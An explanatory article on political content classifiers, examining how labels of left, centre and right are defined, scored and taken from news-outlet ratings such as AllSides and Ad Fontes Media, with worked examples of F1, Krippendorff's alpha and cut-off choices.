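# Fairness and political neutrality in automated content classifiers: whose political categories become ground truth

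## What a political content classifier does and what its labels record

A political classifier is software that assigns a text to a political category. Some classifiers only separate political texts from the rest, while others place a text on the left, in the centre or on the right. Most learn from labelled examples. Developers then score the software against a separate set of labels, which they treat as the correct answers, or ground truth. People choose all these labels, and those with defensible methods can label the same text differently.

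Marc Thiessen, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, writes a column for the Washington Post. AllSides, an American company that rates the politics of news sources, rates the paper Lean Left on its *Washington Post* page and the columnist Right on its *Marc A. Thiessen* page. If he wrote a dry account of a budget dispute, heavy on figures, that a reader would call centrist without seeing the byline or masthead, the column would be left by its outlet, centre by its wording and right by its author. A classifier's developers would have to decide which of these labels it should learn.

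Reading the column is not enough to choose the right label, because people use labels for different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a newspaper's staff lean one way needs a different label from someone checking an article for loaded wording. Thiessen is also not the only Post columnist whose rating differs from the paper's. AllSides' *David Ignatius* page rates another columnist Center, and AllSides' *Paul Waldman* page rates a third Left, though with low confidence. An outlet's politics can also change. In February 2025 the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, announced that its opinion section would defend "personal liberties and free markets", and The Independent later reported Thiessen's boast that the section was now conservative. The newspaper's overall rating was still Lean Left in June 2026.

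### From labelled texts to a score

Developers usually build classifiers by supervised learning. They collect texts, obtain a label for each and set some of the labelled texts aside. A learning algorithm then fits a model to the rest, called the training set, so that the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through a small example in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*. The training set contains five one-line film reviews, three labeled negative and two labeled positive. The algorithm counts how often each word occurs under each label and adds one to every count so that no word has a probability of zero. To classify a new review, it multiplies the probabilities of the review's words under each label, then multiplies by that label's share of the training set. For "predictable with no fun", the result is about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ for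 negative and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for positive, so the algorithm labels the review negative.

If the annotator had labeled the training review "no surprises and very few laughs" positive instead of negative, the same arithmetic would give about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ for negative and 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for positive, so the answer would change to positive. No step in the calculation checks whether the label was sensible. Larger models such as BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, have millions of adjustable weights instead of word counts, but developers fit those weights to labels too.

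Developers divide the texts set aside into two parts. They use the validation or development set to compare versions of the model and adjust settings. They leave the test set unused until the end, because a model can do well just by memorising texts that were used to build it.

Scoring then means comparing the classifier's outputs with the labels on the test set. Say the test set has 100 posts, and the labels mark 20 of them as political:

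| | Label: political | Label: not political |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: political | 15 | 10 |
| Classifier: not political | 5 | 70 |

The 10 posts that the classifier marks as political but that are labeled "not political" are false positives. The 5 political posts that it misses are false negatives. Accuracy is the share of all posts on which classifier and label match, here 85 out of 100. A program that marked every post "not political" would still match 80 labels without identifying any political posts.

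This is why researchers usually report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are also labelled political (15 of 25, or 0.60), and recall is the share of posts labelled political that the classifier flags (15 of 20, or 0.75). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67 here. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 stays close to the lower of the two, as Google explains in its guide for developers. With three categories, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the unweighted average, called macro-F1. Scores of 0.9 for left, 0.9 for right and 0.3 for centre average to 0.7, so the classifier's poor performance on the centre is not visible from macro-F1 alone.

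Most classifiers also have an adjustable threshold. Raising it tends to remove false positives and add false negatives, so somebody has to decide which error is worse. Neither accuracy nor F1 measures whether the errors fall equally on left and right.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much annotators, the people or language models that assign the labels, agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) gives the example of two observers who each judge ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six. Together they give fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two judgements drawn at random from those twenty would differ about 44% of the time (2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19)), and the observers differ on 40% of the items. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442,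 or 0.095, barely better than chance despite 60% raw agreement. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of labels.

Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same judgements give an alpha of 0.743 if the categories are treated as unordered names and 0.815 if they are treated as ranks. A team labelling articles must likewise decide whether left, centre and right are points on a line, which would make left against right a bigger disagreement than left against centre, or just three names. A high alpha does not mean the labels are right, since annotators who share a blind spot will agree with each other.

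### Politicalness, leaning and slant

"Political classification" can refer to at least three tasks. Politicalness is whether a text is political at all. Leaning is the side of a political spectrum to which an annotator or classifier assigns it. Slant is one-sidedness in how the text treats its subject. An opinion piece that argues for rent control but presents the landlords' case fairly leans left and has little slant. A news report on the same law that quotes only tenants is heavily slanted, even if its author never states a view. Nonpolitical texts can also be slanted, such as a harsh restaurant review.

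Even politicalness, probably the easiest of these to judge, requires a decision about what counts as political. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, treat a text as political if politics is its main topic. Ideally, they would have asked whether it expresses a political opinion, because an encyclopaedia article can have a political topic without taking a side, but they lacked data labelled finely enough. They still regard a politicalness filter as a necessary first step. Without one, a classifier whose only labels are left, centre and right would have to assign one of them even to a recipe.

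Slant and leaning are harder to distinguish, partly because the same words are used for both. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) is an audit of web browsers that summarise the news. Its annotation prompt measures slant and its direction, using a scale from −2 to 2 for the ideological bias that an author conveys through framing, with unbiased articles in the centre. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, use "center" for articles with a centrist ideology and explicitly not for articles that lack bias. A plain report of a vote in Congress might therefore belong in the centre under the first scheme but fit none of the labels in the second.

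The Dutch dataset *DpgMedia2019* (2019) handles this better because its annotators answered separate questions about how partisan an article was and which way it leaned. More than half of the answers to the first question were "non-partisan", and about 1% were at the extreme. Most annotators found the second question inapplicable or too difficult to decide. A single forced choice between left, centre and right would have hidden those answers, most likely by recording them as "centre".

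### What a label records

Even after a developer has settled on leaning as the target, the word "left" beside a text can stand for quite different facts.

A political-leaning label may record the author's view. One of the 12 leaning datasets that Volf and Simko collected contains tweets by American politicians, labelled by the writer's party, so a Democrat's tweet about a local football team would count as left. Another two contain statements generated by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and their labels record what someone asked the model to write. Seven of the 12 rely on AllSides, and most of those use an outlet-level label, which is a single label for a news outlet applied to everything it publishes.

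An outlet-level label mostly records the outlet's reputation, which can rest on different kinds of evidence. *QUOTUS* (2015), a study of how news outlets quote political speeches, sorted 22 outlets into those that declare themselves liberal or conservative, or whose owners do, and those only "suspected" of it because several political science studies consistently classify them that way. Most later datasets drop that distinction. An outlet's label also summarises articles that vary in slant. Ad Fontes Media's *Jeff Bezos is Making Changes to the Opinion Section* explains that the Washington Post's "skews left" position is a weighted average of the ratings Ad Fontes analysts gave individual articles.

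The range of political leanings within an outlet is clearer when annotators don't know who published each article. For *In Plain Sight* (2019), annotators read sets of three articles on the same event, from Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post, without knowing which was which. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) used the human labels of political leaning from that collection and found that each outlet had published many centrist articles.

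A label can also track the politics of the audience. In a 2014 Pew survey that AllSides cites, 61% of the Post's audience held left-of-centre views. Audience politics can be hard to separate from labels that are supposed to describe articles. Baly and colleagues trained a model using only the Twitter biographies of each outlet's followers. On articles from outlets absent from its training set, it reached a macro-F1 of 60 out of 100, while BERT scored 36 using the articles themselves. This suggests that the labels are substantially related to who follows the outlet.

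Finally, a label may record a reader's impression, so it depends on who the reader is. In December 2024 AllSides showed 761 people content from the Post with the branding removed. On average, respondents who placed themselves on the left rated it Center, while those in the centre and on the right rated it Lean Left. The published average, −1.01, falls in the Lean Left band, but it depends on how many people from each group took part.

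### What a high score shows

Platforms use political classifiers to decide which posts and advertisements fall under their rules on political content, and advertisers use similar filters to keep their brands away from it. Volf and Simko suggest that news aggregators such as AllSides and Ground News, which show readers coverage from several sides, could also use a classifier to find stories that one side has mostly ignored.

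Social scientists use political content classifiers to measure bias in the press. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three models to label some 22,000 Guardian and BBC articles about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the years before them. DeepSeek's labels consistently leaned left, while those from BERT and Gemini stayed closer to the centre. The prompts for DeepSeek and Gemini didn't define left, right or centre, so it is difficult to say which model's labels, if any, matched what the researchers meant by those terms.

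The same categories matter to AI developers, because the political balance of a language model's training data may affect its answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined three training datasets and found that, among documents it could match to left- or right-leaning outlets, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. The paper states that its margins of error account only for the sampling of documents, with the outlet labels taken "as given".

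That caveat applies to every score in the field. An F1 of 0.9 means that a classifier reproduces its labels well on texts like those in the test set. Three classifiers, trained on outlet labels, author labels and the impressions of blind readers, could each score perfectly on their own test sets and still give the Thiessen column three different labels, each correct by that classifier's ground truth. Researchers differ in how openly they acknowledge this. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) lists AllSides' ratings under "Ground truth annotators" for one of its tasks. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), which used the same collection of articles, calls its labels "reference conventions" and avoids terms that imply correctness. The second practice seems clearly better and takes no extra work.

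A classifier can score well by recognising an article's outlet and ignoring its politics. In Baly and colleagues' dataset of 34,737 articles, 97% have the same label as their outlet. To test for this problem, the researchers trained BERT twice and scored both versions on the same 1,200 articles. Macro-F1 was 80 when the training set included other articles from the same outlets and 36 when it did not. In the second case, accuracy was lower than if the model had given every article the most common label. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) reports a smaller drop for a newer classifier, from above 0.9 to about 0.75 on articles from two unfamiliar outlets. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the test articles came from outlets in the training set.

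A low accuracy score can also mislead. Volf and Simko ran the best available politicalness classifier on a large set of news articles. Every article counted as political because the dataset had left, centre and right labels, and the classifier's accuracy was only 33%. When they read the articles it had marked as non-political, they found that most were indeed non-political, so they used the classifier to clean the dataset.

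## Defining left, centre and right

A team that wants to label articles by political leaning has to define left, centre and right, because the definitions in use can put the same article on opposite sides and differ even more on what counts as centre. The words are so familiar that teams can easily skip this step, particularly when the labels come from somebody else.

### Four definitions and one article

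Suppose an opinion piece asks Congress to legalise cannabis and leave the trade to private firms, with low taxes and no limit on the number of sellers.

The usual approach with American data is to ask which party the piece agrees with. Volf and Simko note that "left" in the datasets they collected mostly stands for liberal ideology and the views of the Democratic Party, and "right" for conservative and Republican views. Ad Fontes Media ties its scale to the parties explicitly. In *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis White Paper*, its founder, Vanessa Otero (2021), puts the line between "skews left" and "hyper-partisan left" at the policy positions of the Democratic leadership, and the equivalent line on the right at those of the Republican leadership. On legalisation, the cannabis piece is close to the Democrats: when the House of Representatives voted in 2022 to end federal prohibition, only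 three Republicans supported the bill. On taxes and licensing the piece is closer to the Republicans, but it counts as left if its main demand, legalisation, decides the label.

Agreeing with a party's policies is also different from favouring the party. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* used a language model to label 13,777 articles for ideological bias and, separately, for stance towards each party. The model labelled 4,203 articles as negative towards Republicans and 2,919 as left of centre. At least 1,284 articles were therefore labelled negative towards Republicans but not left of centre, as a report on a Republican senator's fraud trial might be.

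A team can instead draw up a list of issues and decide in advance which position on each belongs to which side. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, two annotators labelled 200 documents this way, using eight policy areas. Support for a "liberal society" counted as left. The researchers kept only documents whose positions were all on the same side (81 left, 64 right). The cannabis piece would probably score as left on "liberal society" and right on economic policy, in which case they would have excluded it. Their classifier's F1 on the documents they kept was 0.88 for left and 0.87 for right, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 on a set of news articles that included a neutral class. Removing the difficult documents probably explains part of that gap.

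General ideology is a third possibility. Trepanier, in a review of *The Myth of Left and Right*, summarises the conventional account: the left wants more government intervention in the economy and is socially permissive, while the right prefers free markets and traditional values. By this account, the cannabis piece is left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones. Applying a single principle gives a clearer answer, but someone has to choose it. The International Comparative Political Parties Project (ICPP), a dataset on parties around the world, generally treated support for more government activity as left, and its *Issue Orientation and its indicator variables* calls this assignment arbitrary. By that rule the piece is right-wing on both issues, since its writer wants less policing and less regulation. The Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio thought that attitudes to equality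 separated left from right. On his view the label would depend on the writer's reasons, and an argument about unequal arrest rates would move the piece to the left.

The team could also ask readers where the cannabis piece stands politically. *Fine-grained Classification of Political Bias in German News* (Aksenov, Bourgonje and colleagues, 2021) bases its labels on a survey in which 1,065 people rated 40 German news outlets. The piece's rating in such a survey would depend on who took part.

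For most news projects, it seems best to start by defining left, centre and right by positions on issues, because a reader who disputes a label can ask which sentence it was based on. That is much harder when the label is based on a general impression. But an issue-based definition needs a rule for articles that take positions from both sides. Discarding them is a poor rule, because the classifier will be given such articles in use.

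### What the centre contains

The browser audit uses "center" for articles with no ideological bias, whereas Baly and colleagues reserve it for a centrist ideology. Their examples of articles without bias are about sports and technology, so it is unclear where they would put a balanced report on a budget vote. They took their labels from AllSides, so their definition describes categories that other people had applied.

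The budget report clearly belongs in the audit's centre category. In practice, a column that argues for a compromise between the parties also goes there, because the five-point scale from far left to far right has no other place for it.

The training-data study used news articles that experts had rated from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and the researchers treated scores from 3.5 to 4.5 as neutral. When they classified web documents, they also put texts with no political content in the neutral class. They acknowledge that centrism is itself an ideology, but argue that even experts struggle to separate apolitical texts from neutral political ones. For example, a small change can turn a description of a country's tax system into a complaint about its inefficiency. Merging everything else was reasonable because they only wanted to find left- and right-leaning documents, but it would be a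 bad choice for a study of whether the press favours centrist politicians.

| | Meaning of the middle label | Articles with that label |
|---|---|---|
| Baly and colleagues | Centrist ideology | 9,743 of 34,737 (28%) |
| Browser audit | No ideological bias | 8,381 of 13,777 (61%) |
| Training-data study | 3.5 to 4.5 on a 7-point scale | 2,659 of 4,434 (60%) |

The articles came from different outlets and years, so the definitions can't be the only reason these shares differ. But a developer who merges such datasets because they all have a "centre" column is training a classifier on one label with several meanings. Five of the 12 datasets that Volf and Simko collected have no middle label and label every text either left or right.

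The Ad Fontes scale runs from −42 to +42 in seven bands of 12 points, so the middle band covers −6 to +6. Otero acknowledges that three kinds of content can land there: texts with no discernible position, balanced surveys of the competing positions, and arguments for centrist politics, which she calls a political bias in itself. She also warns that the midpoint is not meant to be the best or most valid position. Still, someone who sees only a score of 0 can't tell which kind of text received it. Annotators could fix this with two labels, first recording whether a text takes a political position and then choosing a side only if it does.

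### Moving a cut-off

When labels start out as numbers, somebody also has to decide where the centre ends. For the browser audit, the researchers wanted five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning outlets. They used scores from Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website that rates news sources, and counted an outlet as left below −3.5 and right above +3.5. The same 15 scores give quite different groups with other cut-offs:

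| Cut-off | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| ±3.5 (used in the audit) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ±4 | 2 | 9 | 4 |

CNN, NBC News and the Guardian all score −3.6, so raising the cut-off by half a point changes them from left-leaning to centrist. Reason, a libertarian magazine that scores +3.8, changes from right-leaning to centrist. With a cut-off of ±2, the Associated Press becomes left-leaning and CBS News right-leaning. The choice of cut-off affects every comparison between groups of outlets, but not the audit's labels for individual articles.

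The training-data study uses two cut-offs for the same articles. To test the classifier, the researchers counted scores from 3.5 to 4.5 as neutral, which gave 2,659 neutral, 1,148 left and 627 right articles. To label whole outlets, they ignored only articles at exactly 4.0 and compared the number on each side. An article at 3.5 is therefore neutral in the test but, it appears, left-leaning when they label its publisher. The outlet rule also has no centre category. An outlet with more left than right articles is left-leaning, and every other outlet is right-leaning. This rule made 74 of the 94 outlets left-leaning and 20 right-leaning, and the study used those labels to estimate that 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. The estimate might hold under a stricter rule, but it would be easier to trust if the researchers had reported it under several rules.

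A simple precaution is to publish the original scores and repeat the main analysis with the cut-off moved a little in each direction. If the conclusion changes, readers should know that it depends on the cut-off.

### Other countries

A definition based on Democrats and Republicans doesn't work well in other countries. "Liberal" means left-of-centre in American datasets, while in Germany it is the usual word for the free-market Free Democratic Party. An article defending compulsory public health insurance would look left-wing in the United States but would be very weak evidence of the writer's politics in Germany, where all the main parties accept the system. The researchers in the browser audit at least told their model to define ideology within the American political system. The training-data study also used American cues for its classifier, such as "death tax" for the right and "estate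 tax" for the left, but applied it to English-language documents from across the web. Many of those documents presumably concern British, Indian or Australian politics, where neither phrase is a reliable cue.

Aksenov and colleagues used five classes for German news, from far-left to far-right. They define the centre as 3.5 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale, the same range as in the training-data study, but their scores are survey respondents' average ratings of whole outlets. The scale also mixes leaning with quality. A score of 4 means "minimal partisan tendency", 2 and 6 mean a left- or right-wing "mission" with questionable journalistic values, and 1 and 7 mean extremism with fake news and conspiracy theories. A carefully sourced radical newspaper has no obvious place on this scale, and respondents who trust it might rate it closer to the centre than its politics would justify.

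Finer classes also create practical problems. The German test set has one far-left publisher and one far-right publisher, so a classifier's score for "far-right" measures how it handles a single outlet. The best model reached a macro-F1 of only 43 out of 100.

In *Read Between the Lines*, Lia, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2025) replaced the left-right axis with labels based on stance towards the government. They labelled 200 Bangla news articles about controversial events in Bangladesh as government-leaning (33), neutral (72) or critical of the government (95). This suits a country where earlier studies found that news coverage tends to favour the ruling party, but the middle category was still difficult to label. The two main annotators agreed on 73.5% of the articles, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.574 (like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects for chance), and most of their disagreements were about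 whether an article was neutral. The labels also depend on who is in power. The events run from 2013 to 2025, and Sheikh Hasina's government fell in August 2024, so an article defending Hasina was government-leaning in 2023 but could count as critical of the government two years later.

Another option is to label articles by party, without placing the parties on a spectrum. Gangula and colleagues (2019), as described by Aksenov and colleagues, did this for 1,329 news articles in Telugu, an Indian language, using the region's five main parties. This avoids arguing about which party is left-wing, but makes comparison with other countries almost impossible.

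### The same article in 2012 and 2026

The same problem can arise within one country when party positions change, as they have in the United States. A party-based label for an article calling for high tariffs to protect factory jobs would probably have been left in 2012. In October 2011 most House Democrats had voted against trade agreements with South Korea, Colombia and Panama, which nearly all Republicans supported. The match was never perfect, since a Democratic president had sent those agreements to Congress. By 2026 tariffs were a signature policy of a Republican president, so the same article would now be labelled right.

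A fixed definition gives a fixed answer. Political scientists who study party manifestos often use an index called RILE, short for "right-left". Coders assign each statement in a manifesto to a category, such as support for welfare or for the military. Thirteen categories count as left and 13 as right, and the index is

RILE = % of statements in right categories − % of statements in left categories.

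RILE counts support for tariffs as left and support for free trade as right, so the article leans left in both years. These fixed categories make RILE easy to apply over long periods, but they produce odd results when parties change their positions. Polk and Rosen (2024) note that radical-right leaders such as Marine Le Pen and Giorgia Meloni have campaigned on protecting domestic production. Each such passage in a manifesto would move their parties' RILE scores to the left.

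Researchers at MZES, a social research centre in Mannheim, criticise leading studies for applying the same index to every country and period. Their project, *The Left-Right Ideology*, assumed that competition between parties keeps changing what "left" and "right" mean. Otero takes a similar view. Ad Fontes defines its categories by the positions of current officials and gives its analysts extra training as the meanings of the two words shift on particular issues.

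A definition that changes over time is probably better for describing today's news, but it makes old labels out of date. A classifier trained on party-based labels from 2012 might learn to treat praise for tariffs as a sign of the left. If it were then tested on labels from 2026, it would be marked wrong for an answer that was once correct. Developers who see its score drop may conclude that the model classifies text poorly, when in fact the categories have changed.

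### Is there a neutral definition?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, which he called essentially contested, have no single correct definition. In his view, people who use words such as "democracy" or "art" share enough to argue with each other, but they weigh the parts of the concept differently, and no neutral test can settle whose weighting is right. Left and right fit his account only in part, because he was thinking of terms that everybody uses as praise, and "left" is praise to some people and an insult to others. "Centre" arguably fits better, because many people hear it as "reasonable" and want their own views to be included.

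In *The Myth of Left and Right*, the historian Hyrum Lewis and the political scientist Verlan Lewis (2023) make a stronger claim. They reject what they call the essentialist theory, that a single underlying idea connects each side's positions on tax, abortion, war and everything else. The book defines the myth as "the false belief that there is an essence behind the political spectrum" (quoted by Braver Angels). They argue instead that left and right are tribes, that people adopt the positions of the tribe they belong to, and that those positions can change without limit. Verlan Lewis, replying to an interview about the book, adds that they don't deny that people can think coherently about politics. A libertarian or a Christian may derive many positions from one set of principles, but those principles needn't match either tribe, as with the writer who wants legal cannabis and low taxes.

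The economist Bryan Caplan accepts most of this. In an interview that he and Robin Hanson conducted with the brothers, Caplan put the social theory at 85% true, while they insisted on 100%. His objection, in *Semi-Intellectual*, concerns how fast ideologies change. A rate of 1% a century would be strong evidence for an essence, and 1% a day would be strong evidence against one. The real rate is somewhere in between, so he sees no reason to adopt either extreme. For a classifier, a definition that holds for ten years may be good enough for news from those years, whether or not it captures an essence.

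A different reply is that one dimension predicts a great deal of political behaviour. The best-known evidence comes from NOMINATE, a method that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed for votes in Congress. It gives each legislator a position on a line and each vote two points, one for yes and one for no, and assumes that legislators usually choose the nearer point. A computer searches for the positions that best fit the voting record. Over the history of Congress, a single dimension correctly classifies more than 80% of individual votes. Assuming that everyone votes with the majority gets roughly two-thirds right. Public opinion has some of the same structure. A Washington Examiner review of the Lewis book points out that relatively few people agree strongly with Democrats on immigration but with Republicans on abortion.

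In the Chapel Hill expert survey, specialists place European parties on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), and researchers use the results widely. The training-data study cites this survey, a collection of party manifestos and several studies of political texts in defending the left-right axis as a simplification that has become a standard tool.

This evidence shows that the axis is useful, but not that it has a fixed meaning. NOMINATE uses only data on who votes with whom. If the two parties exchanged their positions on tariffs overnight and every member followed, one line would fit the votes equally well, which is also what the social theory predicts. Party leaders also press legislators to vote together, a constraint that columnists don't face. Some of the other evidence is partly circular. Trastulli, in *Two is better than one?*, observes that most indexes built from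 party manifestos assume a single left-right dimension from the start. The Chapel Hill experts also rate parties separately on economic and social questions, and the cannabis piece would be easy to place on those two scales.

Developers can reasonably use "left", "centre" and "right" to describe who sides with whom in a particular country and period, but they have much less reason to treat "left" as a property of the text itself, like its length or language.

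### Checking that the label measures leaning

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or political leaning, a construct. They call the procedure that turns it into a number or label an operationalisation. Problems arise when people treat the two as the same. One of their examples is software that selects American patients for extra medical care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but used predicted costs as a stand-in. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black.

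Jacobs and Wallach ask people who measure a contested construct to state which meaning they are using. They think it is impractical to require agreement on a single meaning first, as some researchers do. They also distinguish disputes about how to measure an agreed meaning, which evidence may settle, from disputes about which meaning to use, which are about values and won't be settled by more data. Whether the cannabis piece is left because of its demand or right because of its reasoning is a dispute about meaning, so better annotators or a larger model won't resolve it.

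Once a team has written down what the categories mean, it can test whether its labels fit those definitions. The easiest check is for reliability, which involves labelling the same articles again after a few months and comparing the results. A label may change because the work was careless or because what it measures has changed. For example, a party-based label for the tariff article should change.

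Validity, or whether the label measures what it names, is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree. One of their tests is whether the procedure covers the whole construct and nothing else. The German survey scale does badly on this test because it includes journalistic quality. A cue list built around phrases such as "death tax" covers too little, because it can miss a conservative argument written in plain language. The test also covers how the parts combine, so a definition that mentions both economic and social positions but gives no rule for adding them up is incomplete.

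Another test is whether the labels agree with other measures of the same thing. Volf and Simko's results allow a rough version of this test. They used only left and right texts, so guessing would give an F1 of about 50 out of 100. One existing model, trained on liberal and conservative statements written by GPT-4, scored 99 on those statements, 58 on politicians' tweets labelled by party and 43 on news articles labelled by AllSides. Another, trained on the politicians' tweets, scored 74 on them, 81 on the GPT-4 statements and 57 on the news articles. Party and general ideology therefore seem to overlap in short, explicit statements, but neither model classified the news articles well. The texts also differ in length and style, so some of the drop may not be due to different definitions of left and right.

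Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with others that have never been properly checked gives a false sense of security. Two models trained on the same company's ratings will tend to agree even if the ratings are poor.

Labels should also not track things that have little to do with leaning, such as an outlet's house style or how angry an article sounds. They should help predict something that wasn't used to make them. For instance, if a team labels editorials by their positions on issues, the labels should help predict which candidate each newspaper endorses. Finally, it matters what happens when people act on the labels. A definition that does no harm in a study of newspapers may be unacceptable in software used to decide which advertisements can run.

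### What to write down

A usable definition has to settle at least these points before anyone labels an article:

- whether the label describes the text, its author or its publisher, and whether quoted opinions count;
- whether "left" and "right" refer to parties, positions on issues, a general principle or readers' impressions;
- which country's politics applies, and whether the reference date is the day of publication or the day of labelling;
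- how to combine economic, social and other positions when they point in different directions;
- where to put centrist arguments, balanced reports, mixed articles and non-political texts;
- the original scale, the exact cut-offs and what happens to a score that falls on a boundary.

A short definition for American opinion pieces might read as follows. Annotators list the policies the writer supports and compare each with the positions of the two parties' leaders in Congress in the month of publication. They ignore policies on which the leaders agree. An article is left if at least two-thirds of the remaining policies match the Democrats, right if at least two-thirds match the Republicans, and mixed otherwise. Arguments for compromise between the parties get a separate "centrist" label, and articles that support no policy get no leaning label.

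Under this definition, the 2026 tariff article can be labelled right with little dispute. The cannabis piece is still hard to classify. If annotators count low taxes and unlimited licences as one policy, each party matches one item and the piece is mixed. If they count them as two, the Republicans match two out of three and the piece is labelled right. The definition needs another sentence on how to count policies, and testing it on real articles will probably reveal several more such gaps.

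## Taking labels from ratings of news outlets

Once a team has defined its categories, it needs thousands of labelled articles, and paying people to read them is slow and expensive. Many teams instead use outlet-level labels, which give each article the rating of the outlet that published it. These ratings usually come from AllSides, Ad Fontes Media or Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), whose scores the browser audit used. Each rater defines left, centre and right differently, so its definitions can replace the team's own.

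### How the three organisations rate an outlet

| | AllSides | Ad Fontes Media | Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources rated | Over 2,400 | Over 4,770 | About 9,400 |
| Who rates | Panels of six to nine, and members of the public | Over 30 trained analysts, working in threes | Contributors help with research, one editor has the final say |
| Outlet's name hidden? | Only in surveys of the public | No sign of it in the published method | No sign of it in the published method |
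| Smallest sample | 15 headlines and 7 articles (newest method) | 15 articles (2021 figure) | 10 headlines and 5 stories |
| What zero means | Raters see the outlet as centrist on average | No position, balance or centrism, by the standards of US politicians | A mixed economy, balanced social values and balanced coverage |
| How ratings change | New reviews, with less weight on old ones | Analysts keep adding articles | The site reviews the outlet again |

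AllSides rates news outlets on a scale from −6 on the left to +6 on the right. Center covers −0.99 to +0.99, the two "Lean" categories extend to 2.99 on either side, and Left and Right lie beyond them. In an Editorial Review, panellists from the left, centre and right look through an outlet's homepage, headlines, photographs and articles, discuss them, and each give it a score. In a Blind Bias Survey, AllSides removes the branding from an outlet's content and asks members of the public to rate it.

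AllSides averages a panel's scores within each political group, then averages the three groups. Suppose four reviewers on the left give an outlet −2, two in the centre give −3 and one on the right gives −5. A plain average would be −2.7, or Lean Left, while the average of the groups is −3.3, or Left. Grouping is sensible because it keeps the rating from depending on how many reviewers each group had. But it gives left, centre and right equal weight whatever their shares of the population. AllSides says its ratings show the average judgement of all Americans, which would follow only if the groups were about equally large and the raters typical of them. In a post on an earlier survey, however, AllSides wrote that its ratings are not "accurate", since bias is in the eye of the beholder.

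Readers can vote on an AllSides rating, but their votes can only prompt a new review. When several reviews exist, AllSides generally averages them, giving full weight to those from the last seven months, 55% to one from 15 months ago and 10% to one from two years ago. A two-year-old score of −3.5 and a new one of −1.5 would combine to about −1.7.

Staff can also depart from the results of the blind survey, which is the best protection against judging an outlet by its reputation. In AllSides' *February 2023 Blind Bias Survey White Paper* (2023), the public's average rating for One America News Network, a pro-Trump television channel, was 2.06, or Lean Right. AllSides kept the channel at Right after a small panel review. Under AllSides' *Editorial Philosophy*, a panel can override a score if everyone present agrees on the new number, and it may consider outside claims of bias when doing so.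 Some ratings have had neither a survey nor a panel, and a single reviewer can set an initial rating. AllSides publishes a confidence level for its ratings, but a developer who downloads only the category doesn't get it.

The newest AllSides method drops the discussion. Six reviewers independently score a random sample of headlines and articles, and the articles count for more. AllSides (2026) first used this method in December 2025 on The Bulwark, a site founded by conservatives opposed to Donald Trump. The site's rating moved from Lean Right to Left in one step. The articles that reviewers cited as left-wing criticised Trump's security strategy, his immigration policy and his behaviour in cabinet meetings. A conservative could have made any of these criticisms, so the new rating may partly reflect opposition to a Republican president.

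AllSides now gets most of its revenue from selling services to clients such as Newsweek, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, which owns Politico, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Bias Busters* (2025). It also rates the Associated Press. The article reports no case of a client getting a more favorable rating, but researchers who use the ratings as ground truth should know about the arrangement.

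Ad Fontes Media rates individual articles and builds each outlet's score from them. Its *Methodology* describes panels of three analysts, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning. Each reads the article and scores it alone. They then compare scores, discuss discrepancies and adjust their scores if necessary, and the average becomes the article's score. If a large gap remains, a second panel rates the article. The discussion probably catches careless mistakes, but the final scores are no longer independent, so agreement measured from them would overstate how far the analysts agreed at first.

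The balance of each panel depends on who counts as a centrist. Otero describes how applicants in 2021 rated their own views on 18 issues from −2 (decidedly left) to +2 (decidedly right). Ad Fontes initially classed anyone whose total was within 4 points of zero as centrist. Someone decidedly left on nine issues and decidedly right on the other nine would score zero and be classed as a centrist, as would someone with no strong views.

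Ad Fontes gives more weight to articles far from the midpoint when it calculates an outlet's score, and it keeps the exact formula secret. Suppose an outlet has eight articles at 0 and two opinion pieces at −20. The plain average is −4, inside the middle band, but if the opinion pieces counted three times each, the score would be −8.6, or "skews left". Otero defends heavy weights for unreliable articles by arguing that even 5% fabricated content makes a source highly unreliable. That is reasonable for reliability but less convincing for political leaning, because a conservative opinion page doesn't make the same newspaper's court reports conservative. Otero says that the New York Times skews left and the Wall Street Journal skews right largely because of their opinion sections.

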